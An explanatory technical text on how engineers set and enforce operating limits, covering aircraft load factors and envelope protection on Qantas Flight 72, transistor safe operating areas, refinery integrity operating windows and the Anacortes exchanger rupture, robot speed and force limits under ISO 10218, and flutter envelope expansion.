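The Code of Federal Regulations defines limit loads as the largest loads that designers expect in service, and ultimate loads as limit loads multiplied by a factor of safety, usually 1.5. A light aircraft with a limit of 3.8 g must therefore hold together at 5.7 g, and an airliner with a limit of 2.5 g at 3.75 g. Between the limit and ultimate loads, the structure may bend permanently but must not fail.

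Another section of the code lets this factor vary when a failed system affects the loads on the structure. For the rest of the flight after the failure, the factor depends on the probability of the failure per hour multiplied by the average time the aircraft spends in the failed state. A failure with a probability of one in ten million per hour gives a product of 0.0000005 if it lasts five hours and 0.0000001 if it lasts one hour. Rare and brief failures can have a smaller factor, but a failure more common than one in 1,000 flight hours needs the full 1.5.

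### The safe operating area of a transistor

Power transistors, most of them MOSFETs, control large currents in equipment such as motor drives and power supplies. A MOSFET produces little heat when fully on, because the voltage across it is low, or when fully off, because it carries almost no current. In between, both voltage and current can be high, and their product is the rate at which the transistor produces heat. The datasheet therefore plots current against voltage on logarithmic scales and marks the area of permitted combinations. Barr, writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, defines this area by five limits.

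| Limit | What happens there |
|---|---|
| On-resistance | At low voltage, the device's own resistance prevents a larger current |
| Current | The wires inside the package can carry no more |
| Maximum power | The chip as a whole reaches its highest safe temperature |
| Thermal instability | Part of the chip heats up, draws more current and heats up further |
| Breakdown voltage | The device can no longer block the voltage |

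The on-resistance limit is like the stall curve in that the device physically cannot cross it. A circuit can push the device past the other four limits, which may destroy it.

The power limit depends on how long the pulse lasts because silicon takes time to heat up. Engineers measure this effect as thermal impedance, the temperature rise per watt for a pulse of a given length. Analog Devices' *MOSFET Safe Operating Area and Hot Swap Circuits* gives the example of a one-millisecond pulse of 12 volts and 100 amps, or 1,200 watts. The thermal impedance for a pulse of that length is 0.075 °C per watt, so the chip warms by 90 °C and reaches 115 °C if its case stays at 25 °C.

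Turning the calculation round gives the largest permitted power:

*P* = (highest chip temperature − case temperature) / thermal impedance

Nexperia, another chipmaker, uses 175 °C as the maximum chip temperature. With the case at 25 °C, the one-millisecond pulse could then reach 2,000 watts before the chip became too hot. With the case at 100 °C, it could reach only 1,000 watts. If a much longer pulse had an impedance of 0.5 °C per watt, its limit with the case at 25 °C would be 300 watts, or 25 amps at 12 volts. Datasheets therefore show a separate power-limit line for each pulse length, with the shortest pulses allowed the most power.

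This calculation treats the chip as evenly hot, which it may not be. In a MOSFET that is only partly on, a warmer spot conducts more current, which warms it further. According to onsemi, a heat sink does little about these hot spots because it mainly lowers the chip's average temperature. A device can therefore fail at what onsemi calls a "supposedly safe device power level". In a related failure of older bipolar transistors, called second breakdown, the current collapses into a narrow, very hot channel and the voltage across the device suddenly drops.

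Texas Instruments finds the instability limit by destroying devices. A test system applies a pulse of known voltage, current and duration to a transistor, then repeats the pulse at higher currents until the transistor fails. The company considers this more accurate than calculating the limit from a safe temperature rise. But each test gives the failure point of only one transistor, and others of the same model will differ a little, so the published line needs to sit somewhat below the measured failure point.

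A newer device can also have a smaller safe area in one region and a larger one elsewhere. Fusillo and Scrimizzi (2016), in *Low Voltage MOSFET's Behavior in FBSOA*, warn that modern MOSFETs optimised for high currents and fast switching can be less safe when partly on than older designs made for that use. An engineer who replaced an old part with a newer one could therefore operate it outside its envelope without changing the rest of the circuit.

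### When a bound needs a clock

At 12 volts and 100 amps, the transistor may be safe or in danger, depending on how long it has been operating at that point. A monitor that only compares the present voltage and current with fixed limits cannot distinguish the two cases. It must also track elapsed time, or estimate the temperature that the time limit stands in for.

ISO's draft example of "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall" is also a time limit, but the writer chooses the two minutes, whereas the transistor's limit follows from how quickly the chip heats up. If engineers could measure the temperature of the chip's hottest spot directly, they could limit that temperature and would have much less need for a time limit.

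A timer that restarts at each pulse can wrongly pass two one-millisecond pulses with almost no gap between them, which together heat the chip nearly as much as a single two-millisecond pulse. STMicroelectronics' *Correlation between rectangular and triangular power pulses* reports that pulse shape also affects peak temperature and failure current. A monitor therefore needs a record of the system's recent activity to check variables that build up over time.

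### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can also block or resist a command that would take the aircraft outside its envelope, a function called envelope protection.

Airbus uses hard limits. The ATSB describes three sets of control rules, or "laws", on the A330. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, load factor, pitch, roll and speed, and the pilot cannot override them. After certain failures, the aircraft changes to alternate law, which drops some protections, including the one against high angles of attack. After further failures, it changes to direct law, which has no envelope protection and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the pilot's inputs. The computers restrict the pilot less as the systems they depend on fail, but only if those failures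 are detected.

Boeing gave the 777 soft limits. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who turns it harder can keep rolling. An Airbus pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side can bank to about 67 degrees and no further.

Hard limits have an advantage when a pilot must act fast. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without having to find the limit by feel, and the computers will keep the climb as steep as possible without stalling or overloading the aircraft. With soft limits, a frightened pilot might pull through the resistance and stall.

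A hard limit can also make the aircraft lighter. Designers can build for a lower maximum speed only if they can rely on the aircraft not to exceed it, which they can't do if the pilot can override the limiter. A working-group report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposes clearer conditions for using a lower design dive speed on aircraft whose protection the pilot cannot override. In return, the manufacturer would have to consider a steeper upset (15 degrees below the original path) and the possibility that the protection fails.

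The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. An airliner with a limit of 2.5 g must be able to survive 3.75 g, and a pilot about to hit the ground might reasonably accept a bent wing to pull up more tightly. A hard limit prevents the pilot from using that reserve. A pilot can also override a soft limit when the computers' estimate of the aircraft's state is wrong, which matters most when a sensor fails.

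### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously. It found that the flight computers had pitched the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not close to stalling.

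The A330 has three air data units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. Two minutes before the dive, one unit began to send brief false values marked as valid. For most measurements, the flight computers used the median of the three units' values, which a single wrong value cannot shift far. For angle of attack, the designers instead used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with a filter to remove false readings. They avoided the median because sensors 2 and 3 were both on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could give similar wrong values, and the median would be wrong even if sensor 1, on the left, was correct.

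If sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without comparing the sensors again. The filter could handle a single spike, a sudden jump or a steadily drifting value. But if one short spike started the timer and another was present when it ran out, the computers accepted the second spike as real.

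Airbus's simulations reproduced the dive with a false value of 50.6 degrees from sensor 1 and a correct value of 2.3 degrees from sensor 2. Their average is about 26 degrees, far above the normal range of 1 to 10. Two protective functions responded together, one adding 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other 6. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to return to its assigned height. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the computers pitched the aircraft down again, less sharply.

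Flight 72 was inside its flight envelope until the protection acted. The limiter compared its bound with an incorrect estimate of 26 degrees, which was high enough to trigger it. A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the computers would have switched to alternate law and dropped the protection responsible for 4 of the 10 degrees.

A pilot override would probably have helped partly. The captain reacted at once, so he could have shortened the dive, but the elevators would already have started to move. A soft limit that only made the controls heavier would not have moved the elevators unless the pilot yielded to it.

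The A330's designers had also limited the protective functions themselves, which made a worse accident unlikely. Each function could move the elevators only so far, and the one responsible for 6 of the 10 degrees ordered in the first dive did not operate at low speed or with the landing gear down. Below 500 feet, the other function had to detect a high angle of attack for two seconds before it acted. Since the computers rejected any unit whose false value lasted more than one second, brief spikes could not trigger this function near the ground. At cruising height, the same two-second delay would have cut the elevator movement ordered in the first dive from 10 degrees to 6, about as much as the computers ordered in the second dive, but it would also have slowed the response to a real stall.

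This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The ATSB judged that rate to be within the certification limits for a failure of that severity. The fault was rare, but the rate doesn't show whether hard limits are better than soft ones, since it doesn't count the stalls and overspeeds that the protection prevented. Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate. The ATSB advised designers to test how a system responds to different inputs in every mode, especially when it changes modes.

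## Why do process plants set several limits on one variable?

Plant engineers set several limits on a refinery pipe's temperature, with a different response at each, because how quickly the pipe fails depends on how hot it runs. A pilot who pulls too hard can break a wing in a second, but a pipe that runs slightly too hot may last for years, though fewer than its designers planned. One that runs far too hot may burst within days.

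Process plants call these limits integrity operating windows. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, describes how to set them in its Recommended Practice 584. The current edition, *Integrity Operating Windows, Second Edition* (2021), defines them as limits on process variables that can affect the equipment's integrity if the plant operates outside them "for a predetermined period of time". The bound therefore includes a duration, as it does for a transistor, but in a process plant the duration can be months.

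### From damage to limits

Engineers choose the limits by working out what could damage each piece of equipment and which variables control that damage. *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), an accident report from the US Chemical Safety Board, gives the example of sulphur compounds, which thin steel at 450 to 800 °F (about 230 to 430 °C). A refinery might therefore limit both the temperature of a pipe and the sulphur content of the oil in it. Flow may need both an upper and a lower limit, because fast-moving liquid can erode a pipe and slow-moving liquid can let a furnace tube overheat.

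Equipment still suffers damage inside its integrity operating windows. *Implementing Integrity Operating Window Program*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, describes the windows as limits on variation before equipment begins to suffer damage, which is a little too strong. *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020), from Inspectioneering, a journal for equipment inspectors, says that damage inside the limits should be predictable, but not necessarily slow. Inspectors can plan around a known rate of damage, but outside the limits they may find damage they did not expect.

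API sorts the limits into three tiers.

| Tier | What happens beyond the limit | Timescale of the damage | Who mainly responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The equipment deteriorates rapidly | Hours to days | Operators, or an automatic shutdown |
| Standard | Damage speeds up, or a new kind begins, if the breach lasts | Weeks to months, or before the next planned shutdown | Operators and integrity engineers |
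| Informational | A slow trend may shorten the equipment's life | Long term | Specialists such as corrosion engineers |

These timescales describe the damage, so the response has to come sooner. Each plant sets its own deadlines, and Inspenet's *Asset Integrity! Integrity Operation Scenario (IOW) API RP 584* notes that the response to a standard limit can vary with the risk from the equipment. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) describes a zone between the target range and the critical limits where operation could shorten the equipment's life without posing an immediate danger. Operating there often requires close monitoring and the integrity team's involvement, but may not require an immediate response. *Using Rolling Averages for IOW "Informational" Monitoring* (Gysbers, 2017) points out that operators may have no direct control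 over the variable behind an informational limit, which is partly why these limits go to specialists.

The records have to suit the type of limit. When a temperature exceeds a standard limit, the record is of little use unless it gives the temperature reached and how long it stayed above the limit. For an informational limit, the specialist needs the trend over months or years.

### An invented furnace tube

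Imagine a steel tube that carries oil through a furnace. Hot metal under pressure slowly stretches, a process called creep, and eventually splits. Suppose that this tube would last 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, at its normal temperature of 600 °C, and that its life halves with every further 10 °C. At a temperature *T*, its life in hours is then:

*L*(*T*) = 100,000 × 2^((600 − *T*)/10)

The plant sets three limits. Like the tube, the limits and responses are invented.

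| Limit | Temperature | Life if held there | Response | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 610 °C | 50,000 hours | A corrosion engineer reviews the trend each month | Monthly temperature history |
| Standard | 620 °C | 25,000 hours | The operator adjusts the burners within a day, and an integrity engineer recalculates the tube's life within a week | Temperature and duration of every breach |
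| Critical | 700 °C | 98 hours | The operator cuts the fuel at once, and an inspector checks the tube before restart | Peak, duration, action taken and inspection result |

To estimate how much life the tube has used, the engineer divides the hours spent at each temperature by the tube's life at that temperature, and adds up the results:

*D* = *h*₁/*L*₁ + *h*₂/*L*₂ + …

The tube should fail at about *D* = 1. Suppose it has spent 40,000 hours at 600 °C, which gives *D* = 0.40. Deposits inside the tube then raise the metal to 640 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Its life at 640 °C is only 6,250 hours, so those six weeks use up another 0.16. The tube now has 44,000 hours left at its normal temperature, instead of the 59,000 it would have had if it had stayed at 600 °C. It has lost 15,000 hours of life, or about 20 months, although the temperature never came within 60 degrees of the critical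 limit.

With only the critical limit, nobody would have had to respond. A single limit at 620 °C, with a shutdown at every breach, would protect the tube, but the plant would stop and restart far more often, which is itself dangerous. According to industry guidance cited by the CSB, 60 to 75% of major incidents in continuous processes between 1970 and 1989 occurred outside normal operation. Several tiers let the plant respond early to a small breach without treating it as an emergency.

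Twenty separate breaches of 50 hours at 640 °C would use as much life as the single breach of 1,000 hours. If the engineer were told only about breaches longer than three days, he or she would hear about none of the twenty. Unlike a transistor, which cools between pulses, the tube doesn't recover between breaches, so the record has to cover its whole working life. Average temperatures can also mislead. A tube that spends half its time at 580 °C and half at 620 °C averages 600 °C, but uses up its life about twice as fast as one held steadily at 600 °C.

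### Alarms, trips and design limits

A window specifies where a limit lies. An alarm warns the operator that the temperature is near or past the limit, and a trip shuts equipment down without waiting for the operator. In the invented furnace, an alarm at 690 °C would give the operator some time to act before the critical limit, and a trip at 720 °C could cut off the fuel if the operator failed to. A trip at 620 °C would make little sense, since the tube could run at that temperature for almost three years. According to Inspectioneering's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2025), control systems can now raise alarms and track breaches automatically, and plants can add automatic shutdowns for some of the most important windows.

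Design limits state what pressure and temperature the equipment can take, assuming the metal is sound. A heat exchanger at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, had a maximum working pressure of 655 psig (about 45 bar) at 650 °F (343 °C), and a relief valve on a vessel downstream was set to open at 585 psig. In 2010 the exchanger burst within its design limits because its steel had been cracking for years. Operating data showed that it had not exceeded its design temperature, and the relief valve, which worked correctly when investigators tested it afterwards, had not opened.

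### The explosion at Anacortes

The exchanger was one of six that heated naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, and hydrogen on the way to a reactor. They stood in two banks of three, so workers could clean one bank while the other ran. Just after midnight on 2 April 2010, workers were restarting a clean bank when an exchanger in the other bank split open at its welds. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500 °F (260 °C) escaped and caught fire, killing one supervisor and six operators. The written procedure called for a single operator outside, but the exchangers often leaked during restarts, and the extra workers were probably there partly to deal with the leaks.

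The CSB traced the rupture to high temperature hydrogen attack. Hydrogen atoms are small enough to enter hot steel, where they react with carbon to form methane. Methane molecules are too large to escape, so pressure builds inside the metal and opens tiny fissures, which join into cracks. Inspectors can easily miss the early damage, and by the time the cracks are large enough to find reliably, the vessel may be close to failure.

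Refineries relied on a graph called the Nelson curves to avoid this. It plots temperature against hydrogen partial pressure, the part of the total gas pressure due to hydrogen, with a separate curve for each type of steel. Hydrogen attack is possible above a steel's curve, and engineers expected none below it. George Nelson drew the first curves in 1949 from the industry's experience of failures, and API later published them in its Recommended Practice 941.

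The evidence behind the curves was limited. Nobody found Nelson's original data after his death. Later additions came from companies that chose to report their failures. The reporting form had fields for average and maximum temperatures but only one for hydrogen pressure. Tesoro did not formally report the Anacortes failure to API.

CSB estimated that the hottest of the cracked welds had run just below the curve for carbon steel, where it was supposed to be safe. The coldest damaged weld had run 70 to 120 °F (39 to 67 °C) below the curve. The hottest section of the exchanger had at times run above the curve, but investigators found no hydrogen attack there, probably because a stainless steel lining protected it.

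These figures are estimates. The exchanger had no temperature instruments, so CSB calculated its temperatures from readings at the two ends of the bank. CSB also had to assume how deposits were distributed among the exchangers. It modelled only ten days between 2007 and 2010, out of 38 years of service, so the welds could have run hotter in some earlier year. But CSB learned of at least eight other refinery incidents in which companies reported hydrogen attack below the curve, and modelling errors at Anacortes seem unlikely to explain those.

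### A measurement that depended on itself

Even if the curve had been correct, the refinery could not have properly compared the exchanger's operating conditions with it. The company's procedure required temperature measurements only for equipment running within 25 °F or 25 psi of the curve, but without measurements, nobody could tell whether the exchanger was that close. A 1996 safety review had listed temperature limits based on the curve as a safeguard, but the plant had no instrument at the exchanger's inlet to check them. Later reviews used the exchanger's design figures, or estimates close to them, although built-up deposits made it run hotter. The reviews also recorded the whole shell as lined with stainless steel, when only one of its four sections was.

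In its replies to comments on the draft report, the CSB argued that measured inlet temperatures would have shown part of the exchanger running above the curve, which would probably have led Tesoro to act. That seems right, but the warning would have come from the lined section, which was undamaged. Temperatures measured at the welds that later split would have been below the curve.

### How the standard changed

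CSB wanted API to prohibit carbon steel in processes above 400 °F (204 °C) with a hydrogen partial pressure above 50 psia (3.4 bar). It also wanted API to require companies to check actual operating conditions and, where feasible, to use steels that resist hydrogen attack. API's existing document had few firm requirements: it used "should" 27 times and "shall" once.

The new edition that API published in February 2016 has two curves for carbon steel, one for welds heat-treated to relieve stress and a lower one for welds that were not, like those at Anacortes. The lower curve lies beneath 13 newly reported failures, but CSB warned in a safety alert that this curve still allows some of the conditions in which the Tesoro exchanger cracked. API also added two uses of "shall", both about heat treatment.

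API replied that the industry designs equipment to run at least 50 °F below the curve. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, API's document does not include that figure, and a design margin applies only to new equipment, while old equipment is at greater risk. In July 2016 the Board closed its recommendation as "Unacceptable Action". Some companies add their own margin. Max Lawrence of Shell said that Shell applies a safety factor to the curves, in comments published by AFPM, a refiners' trade association.

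The new curves also leave out time. *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves*, by the engineering consultancy E2G, reports that for average material the 2016 curves for several steels correspond to failure after about 20 years. Becht, another consultancy, found that its own carbon steel curves for 200,000 hours (about 23 years) closely matched API's. A vessel can therefore operate below the curve and still fail if it stays in service long enough. Both firms have drawn separate curves for different lengths of service, which would let an engineer account for a vessel's age.

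Accounting for the exchanger's age would not have been enough at Anacortes if the temperature still came from the design. API already had a formula, in a different document, that combined temperature, hydrogen pressure and hours of service. When CSB entered the exchanger's design conditions and 38 years of service, the result was "Low Susceptibility".

Tiers would have helped with only part of the problem. The refinery could have set a critical limit on the curve itself, a standard limit 25 °F below it and an informational limit 50 °F below it. With a thermometer in place, the hottest cracked weld would probably have crossed the two lower limits, and an engineer might have investigated it before it split. The coldest damaged weld would have crossed none of the three. Lower tiers can make up for a small error in the curve, but a large error makes every limit derived from it wrong too.

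Correcting a limit requires evidence from actual failures, and most plants have had few. By 2014, Tesoro had a standard for integrity operating windows that covered 51 damage mechanisms. The standard required a review only every ten years, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that it did not provide for considering incidents at other companies.

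## How are robots kept within safe speed and force near people?

Robot engineers calculate how far a person and a robot arm can travel before the arm stops. For contact, they use force limits from tests in which a device pressed on volunteers until they felt pain. Both methods avoid relying on injuries for evidence, whereas refinery engineers drew the Nelson curves from equipment that had already failed.

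ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. In Part 1, for manufacturers, ISO (2025) treats a robot as partly completed machinery. In Part 2, for the integrators who turn the robot into a working installation, ISO (2025) covers the whole "robot application", which includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as safe to share with people. To use ISO's examples, the same arm might carry a box of paper tissues or a hot metal bolt, and the bolt can burn someone at any speed. The workspace also matters, because an arm beside a wall can trap a hand that it would otherwise push aside.

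Until 2025, the detailed rules for sharing a workspace were in a separate 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. The new Part 2 includes most of them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces where each rule went. The formula for the distance between robot and person is now in a binding annex. The force and pressure limits are in an annex that only gives guidance, but the main text refers to it and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

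### Keeping a distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stay far enough from a person to stop before they touch. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) lists the terms that add up to this distance, called the protective separation distance.

Suppose a robot moving at 1.0 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, slowing evenly. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers must assume if they do not monitor people's speed.

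| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance, for how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| Uncertainty in the positions of person and robot | Assumed | 0.10 m |
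| Total | | 1.19 m |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the total. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds and the required distance falls to 0.79 metres, mostly because the person has less time to walk.

A controller can also work backwards from the distance to the speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. Let *S* be the current distance, *v*ₕ the person's speed, *t*ᵣ the reaction time, *a* the robot's braking deceleration and *A* the sum of the two allowances. The highest safe speed is then:

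*v*ₘₐₓ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*at*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*S* − *A*)) − *at*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

In the example, this gives 1.0 m/s at 1.19 metres and 0.78 m/s at 1 metre. At 0.46 metres it gives zero, so the robot must be stationary by the time the person gets that close.

A simpler arrangement uses fixed zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors a protective field with a warning field around it. The robot runs at normal speed while both are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field.

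The calculated distance is only as accurate as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for the UR10e, a commercial arm, before adding allowances for the sensor. It assumes that the arm moves at 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds, over 0.05 metres. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, which would raise the total to 0.436 metres. The assumed reaction time is also only 4 milliseconds, or two cycles of the robot's controller. If a sensor took another 0.1 seconds to detect the person, the person and the arm would come 0.66 metres closer together in that time.

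### Limiting the force of contact

Some tasks need a person within arm's reach, where separation monitoring would keep the robot stopped. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but limits the force of contact. The controller cannot directly set the force of a collision in advance, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive this conversion from a model of two masses with a spring between them. The masses represent the robot and the body part, and the spring represents the flesh. On impact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. If the robot hits at speed *v*, conservation of momentum means that the spring then holds energy of ½*μv*², where:

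*μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

Here *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision. A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* holds energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

*v*ₘₐₓ = *F*ₘₐₓ / √(*μk*)

ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg because a standing person cannot pull the leg away. Under the specification, the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload.

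The force limit depends on the part of the body and the type of contact. For impacts shorter than half a second, the limit is at least twice the limit for clamping, because tissue tolerates a brief load better. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forearm has a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and limits of 100 newtons when clamped and 200 newtons in a brief impact. A robot with 12 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload has an effective mass of 8 kg, which makes *μ* 1.6 kg. The robot may then hit a free forearm at up to 0.79 m/s.

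Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for lowering the force limit for clamping but keeping the same masses, as if the forearm could still recoil. In the example, halving the force limit lowers the permitted speed to 0.40 m/s. But a forearm pinned against a table behaves like an immovable mass, so *μ* becomes the robot's full 8 kg and the model supports only 0.18 m/s, less than half the speed the specification's method would allow.

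They also cite experiments showing that the rule for the robot's effective mass is often too cautious. The true mass changes with the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. If the rule overestimates it, the robot runs slower than necessary, while an underestimate can let the robot hit too hard.

The tool matters because pressure can hurt even when the total force is low. Force equals pressure multiplied by contact area, so when pressure is the tighter limit, doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the permitted speed. A gripper with a narrow edge lowers the permitted speed. An integrator who changes the gripper may therefore need a new speed limit for the same arm.

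### The pain studies behind the limits

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a measuring device slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. ISO/TS 15066 takes its limits partly from this study and partly from earlier German recommendations on acceptable forces. The Mainz tests covered only slow contact, so its doubling of the limits for brief impacts is based on other biomechanical research.

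Using pain as the limit should leave a margin before injury. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) assume that pain begins below the threshold for mild injury.

People vary widely in how much force causes them pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 40 men at 29 places on the body. Pain began at about 24 ± 17 newtons in the most sensitive place and 107 ± 66 newtons in the least sensitive. The most force the men could bear ranged from about 90 to 430 newtons, depending on the place. These measurements come from one group and are not ISO's limits, but with so much variation, any single limit for a body part will be painful for some people and needlessly strict for others.

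The percentile used to set a force limit determines what share of people would feel pain at that limit. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 people with impacts. To compare its results with earlier studies, it used the 75th percentile of the forces at which pain began, a level at which about three quarters of people would already feel pain. Results varied considerably between studies because each used different contact conditions.

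Several of the newer studies tested only men. Park and colleagues tested 90 Korean men, and *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* tested 11 men because its funder asked to exclude differences between the sexes. This makes the comparison of contact areas cleaner, but results from men alone are a weak basis for limits that must also protect women.

### How the limits are enforced

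A task program might command the arm to move to a shelf at 1.5 m/s. A separate safety function measures the arm's speed and stops the arm if it exceeds the limit, regardless of the command. Other safety functions can restrict where the robot moves, limit its stopping time and distance, or check that a stopped robot stays still. According to ISO, these functions can be in the robot, a protective device such as a scanner, or a combination of the two.

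The settings also need protection. Hartmann and colleagues describe new rules under which the safety software calculates a checksum, a short code, from its settings. If somebody raises a speed limit, the checksum changes, and an inspector can see that the settings no longer match the approved ones.

Safety functions must also be reliable. The standard grades them by performance level, from a to e. For most robots, ISO 10218-1 requires level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or an equivalent grade called SIL 2. The 2025 edition allows the lower level b for a new Class I, which covers robots with a moving arm of no more than 10 kg, a force of no more than 50 newtons and a speed of no more than 250 mm/s. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, expects the vast majority of robots to be in Class II, which has the stricter requirement. Even a Class I robot could hurt someone,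 since 50 newtons is about twice the average force at which pain began in the most sensitive place in the study of 40 men.

When a person comes too close, the safety function triggers a protective stop, which halts the arm automatically. An emergency stop is triggered by a person pressing a button. After a protective stop, monitoring can keep the arm still while its motors remain powered, and an interlock prevents it from restarting until the required conditions are met. If the power fails, the arm must hold a safe position so that it doesn't drop its load or fall on someone.

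Stopping is harder for a robot that has to balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance control and on where it is in its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the person. Its developers could therefore only calculate a separation distance from the worst stopping time they had measured, and did not claim that the distance was certified.

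### Do safe limits make robots too slow?

Critics of the separation rules argue that cautious limits waste time. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls standard separation monitoring over-reactive, and *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) identifies safety slowdowns as a major reason why task completion times vary. Repeated stops also give workers a reason to bypass the sensor that causes them. A new annex on manual loading stations in the 2025 standard includes advice on preventing this. Hartmann and colleagues give no figures for how often people bypass safeguards, so their review does not show whether tighter limits make bypassing more common.

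One way to reduce lost production time is to let the limits change with the situation. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a system that surrounds each link of the arm with an imaginary sphere. The spheres grow when the robot speeds up and shrink when it slows down, and the robot stops if a person enters one. Production took 11% longer than it would have if the robot had never reacted to people. It took even longer with a conventional system that slowed the robot according to its distance from people. This is one result on one platform, but it suggests that much of the lost time comes from crude safety zones and can be recovered without removing the protection.

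Measuring how people actually move may bring further savings. If a sensor shows that the person in the worked example is standing still, and the controller uses a speed of zero instead of 1.6 m/s, the required distance falls from 1.19 to 0.55 metres. But the person can start walking at any moment, and the extra 0.64 metres was there to protect them if they did. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance* therefore proposes a limit that also accounts for the person's acceleration. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* instead proposes redrawing the zones using records of where operators usually stand, which could save space and time. However, a zone fitted to usual behaviour could fail to protect someone who does something unusual, such as reaching for a dropped part.

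Limits that respond to conditions should sometimes become stricter. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates that the required distance between a robot and a person rises from 1.90 metres to about 2.86 metres when the robot reacts 0.06 seconds later, brakes more weakly and has 0.10 metres more uncertainty in its measurements. The weaker braking alone adds 0.70 metres. A person standing 2 metres away would meet the original limit but be about 0.86 metres too close under the new one.

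## What evidence justifies widening an operating envelope?

A robot integrator who wants a faster arm can use a formula to calculate the separation distance needed at the new speed. An aircraft designer can also calculate the speed at which a wing will begin to flutter, but the calculation may be wrong, and flying past the true limit can break the aircraft. Test teams therefore increase speed in small steps and check after each one whether the aircraft behaves as predicted. They call this build-up, or envelope expansion. Robotaxi companies also expand in steps, adding streets, hours and speeds, but they have no measurement that shows as clearly how close they are to the limit.

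### Clearing an aircraft for flutter

A wing knocked at low speed vibrates briefly and comes to rest. The damping ratio describes how quickly the vibration dies away. At a ratio of 0.04, each swing is about 22% smaller than the one before. At zero the vibration continues indefinitely, and below zero it grows. Flutter begins at the speed where the damping ratio reaches zero.

The team starts well below the predicted flutter speed. It shakes the aircraft, measures the frequency and damping of each vibration, and compares them with the predictions. It then extrapolates the damping trend to the next test speed, and flies at that speed only if the extrapolated damping stays above a set minimum.

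Suppose an aircraft has a damping ratio of 0.10 at 200 knots and 0.08 at 220. A straight line through these points gives 0.06 at 240 knots and zero at 300. The test team flies at 240 knots and measures 0.045. The aircraft is still stable, but damping is falling faster than predicted, and a line through the last two points reaches zero at about 266 knots. The team should find out why the prediction was wrong before flying any faster.

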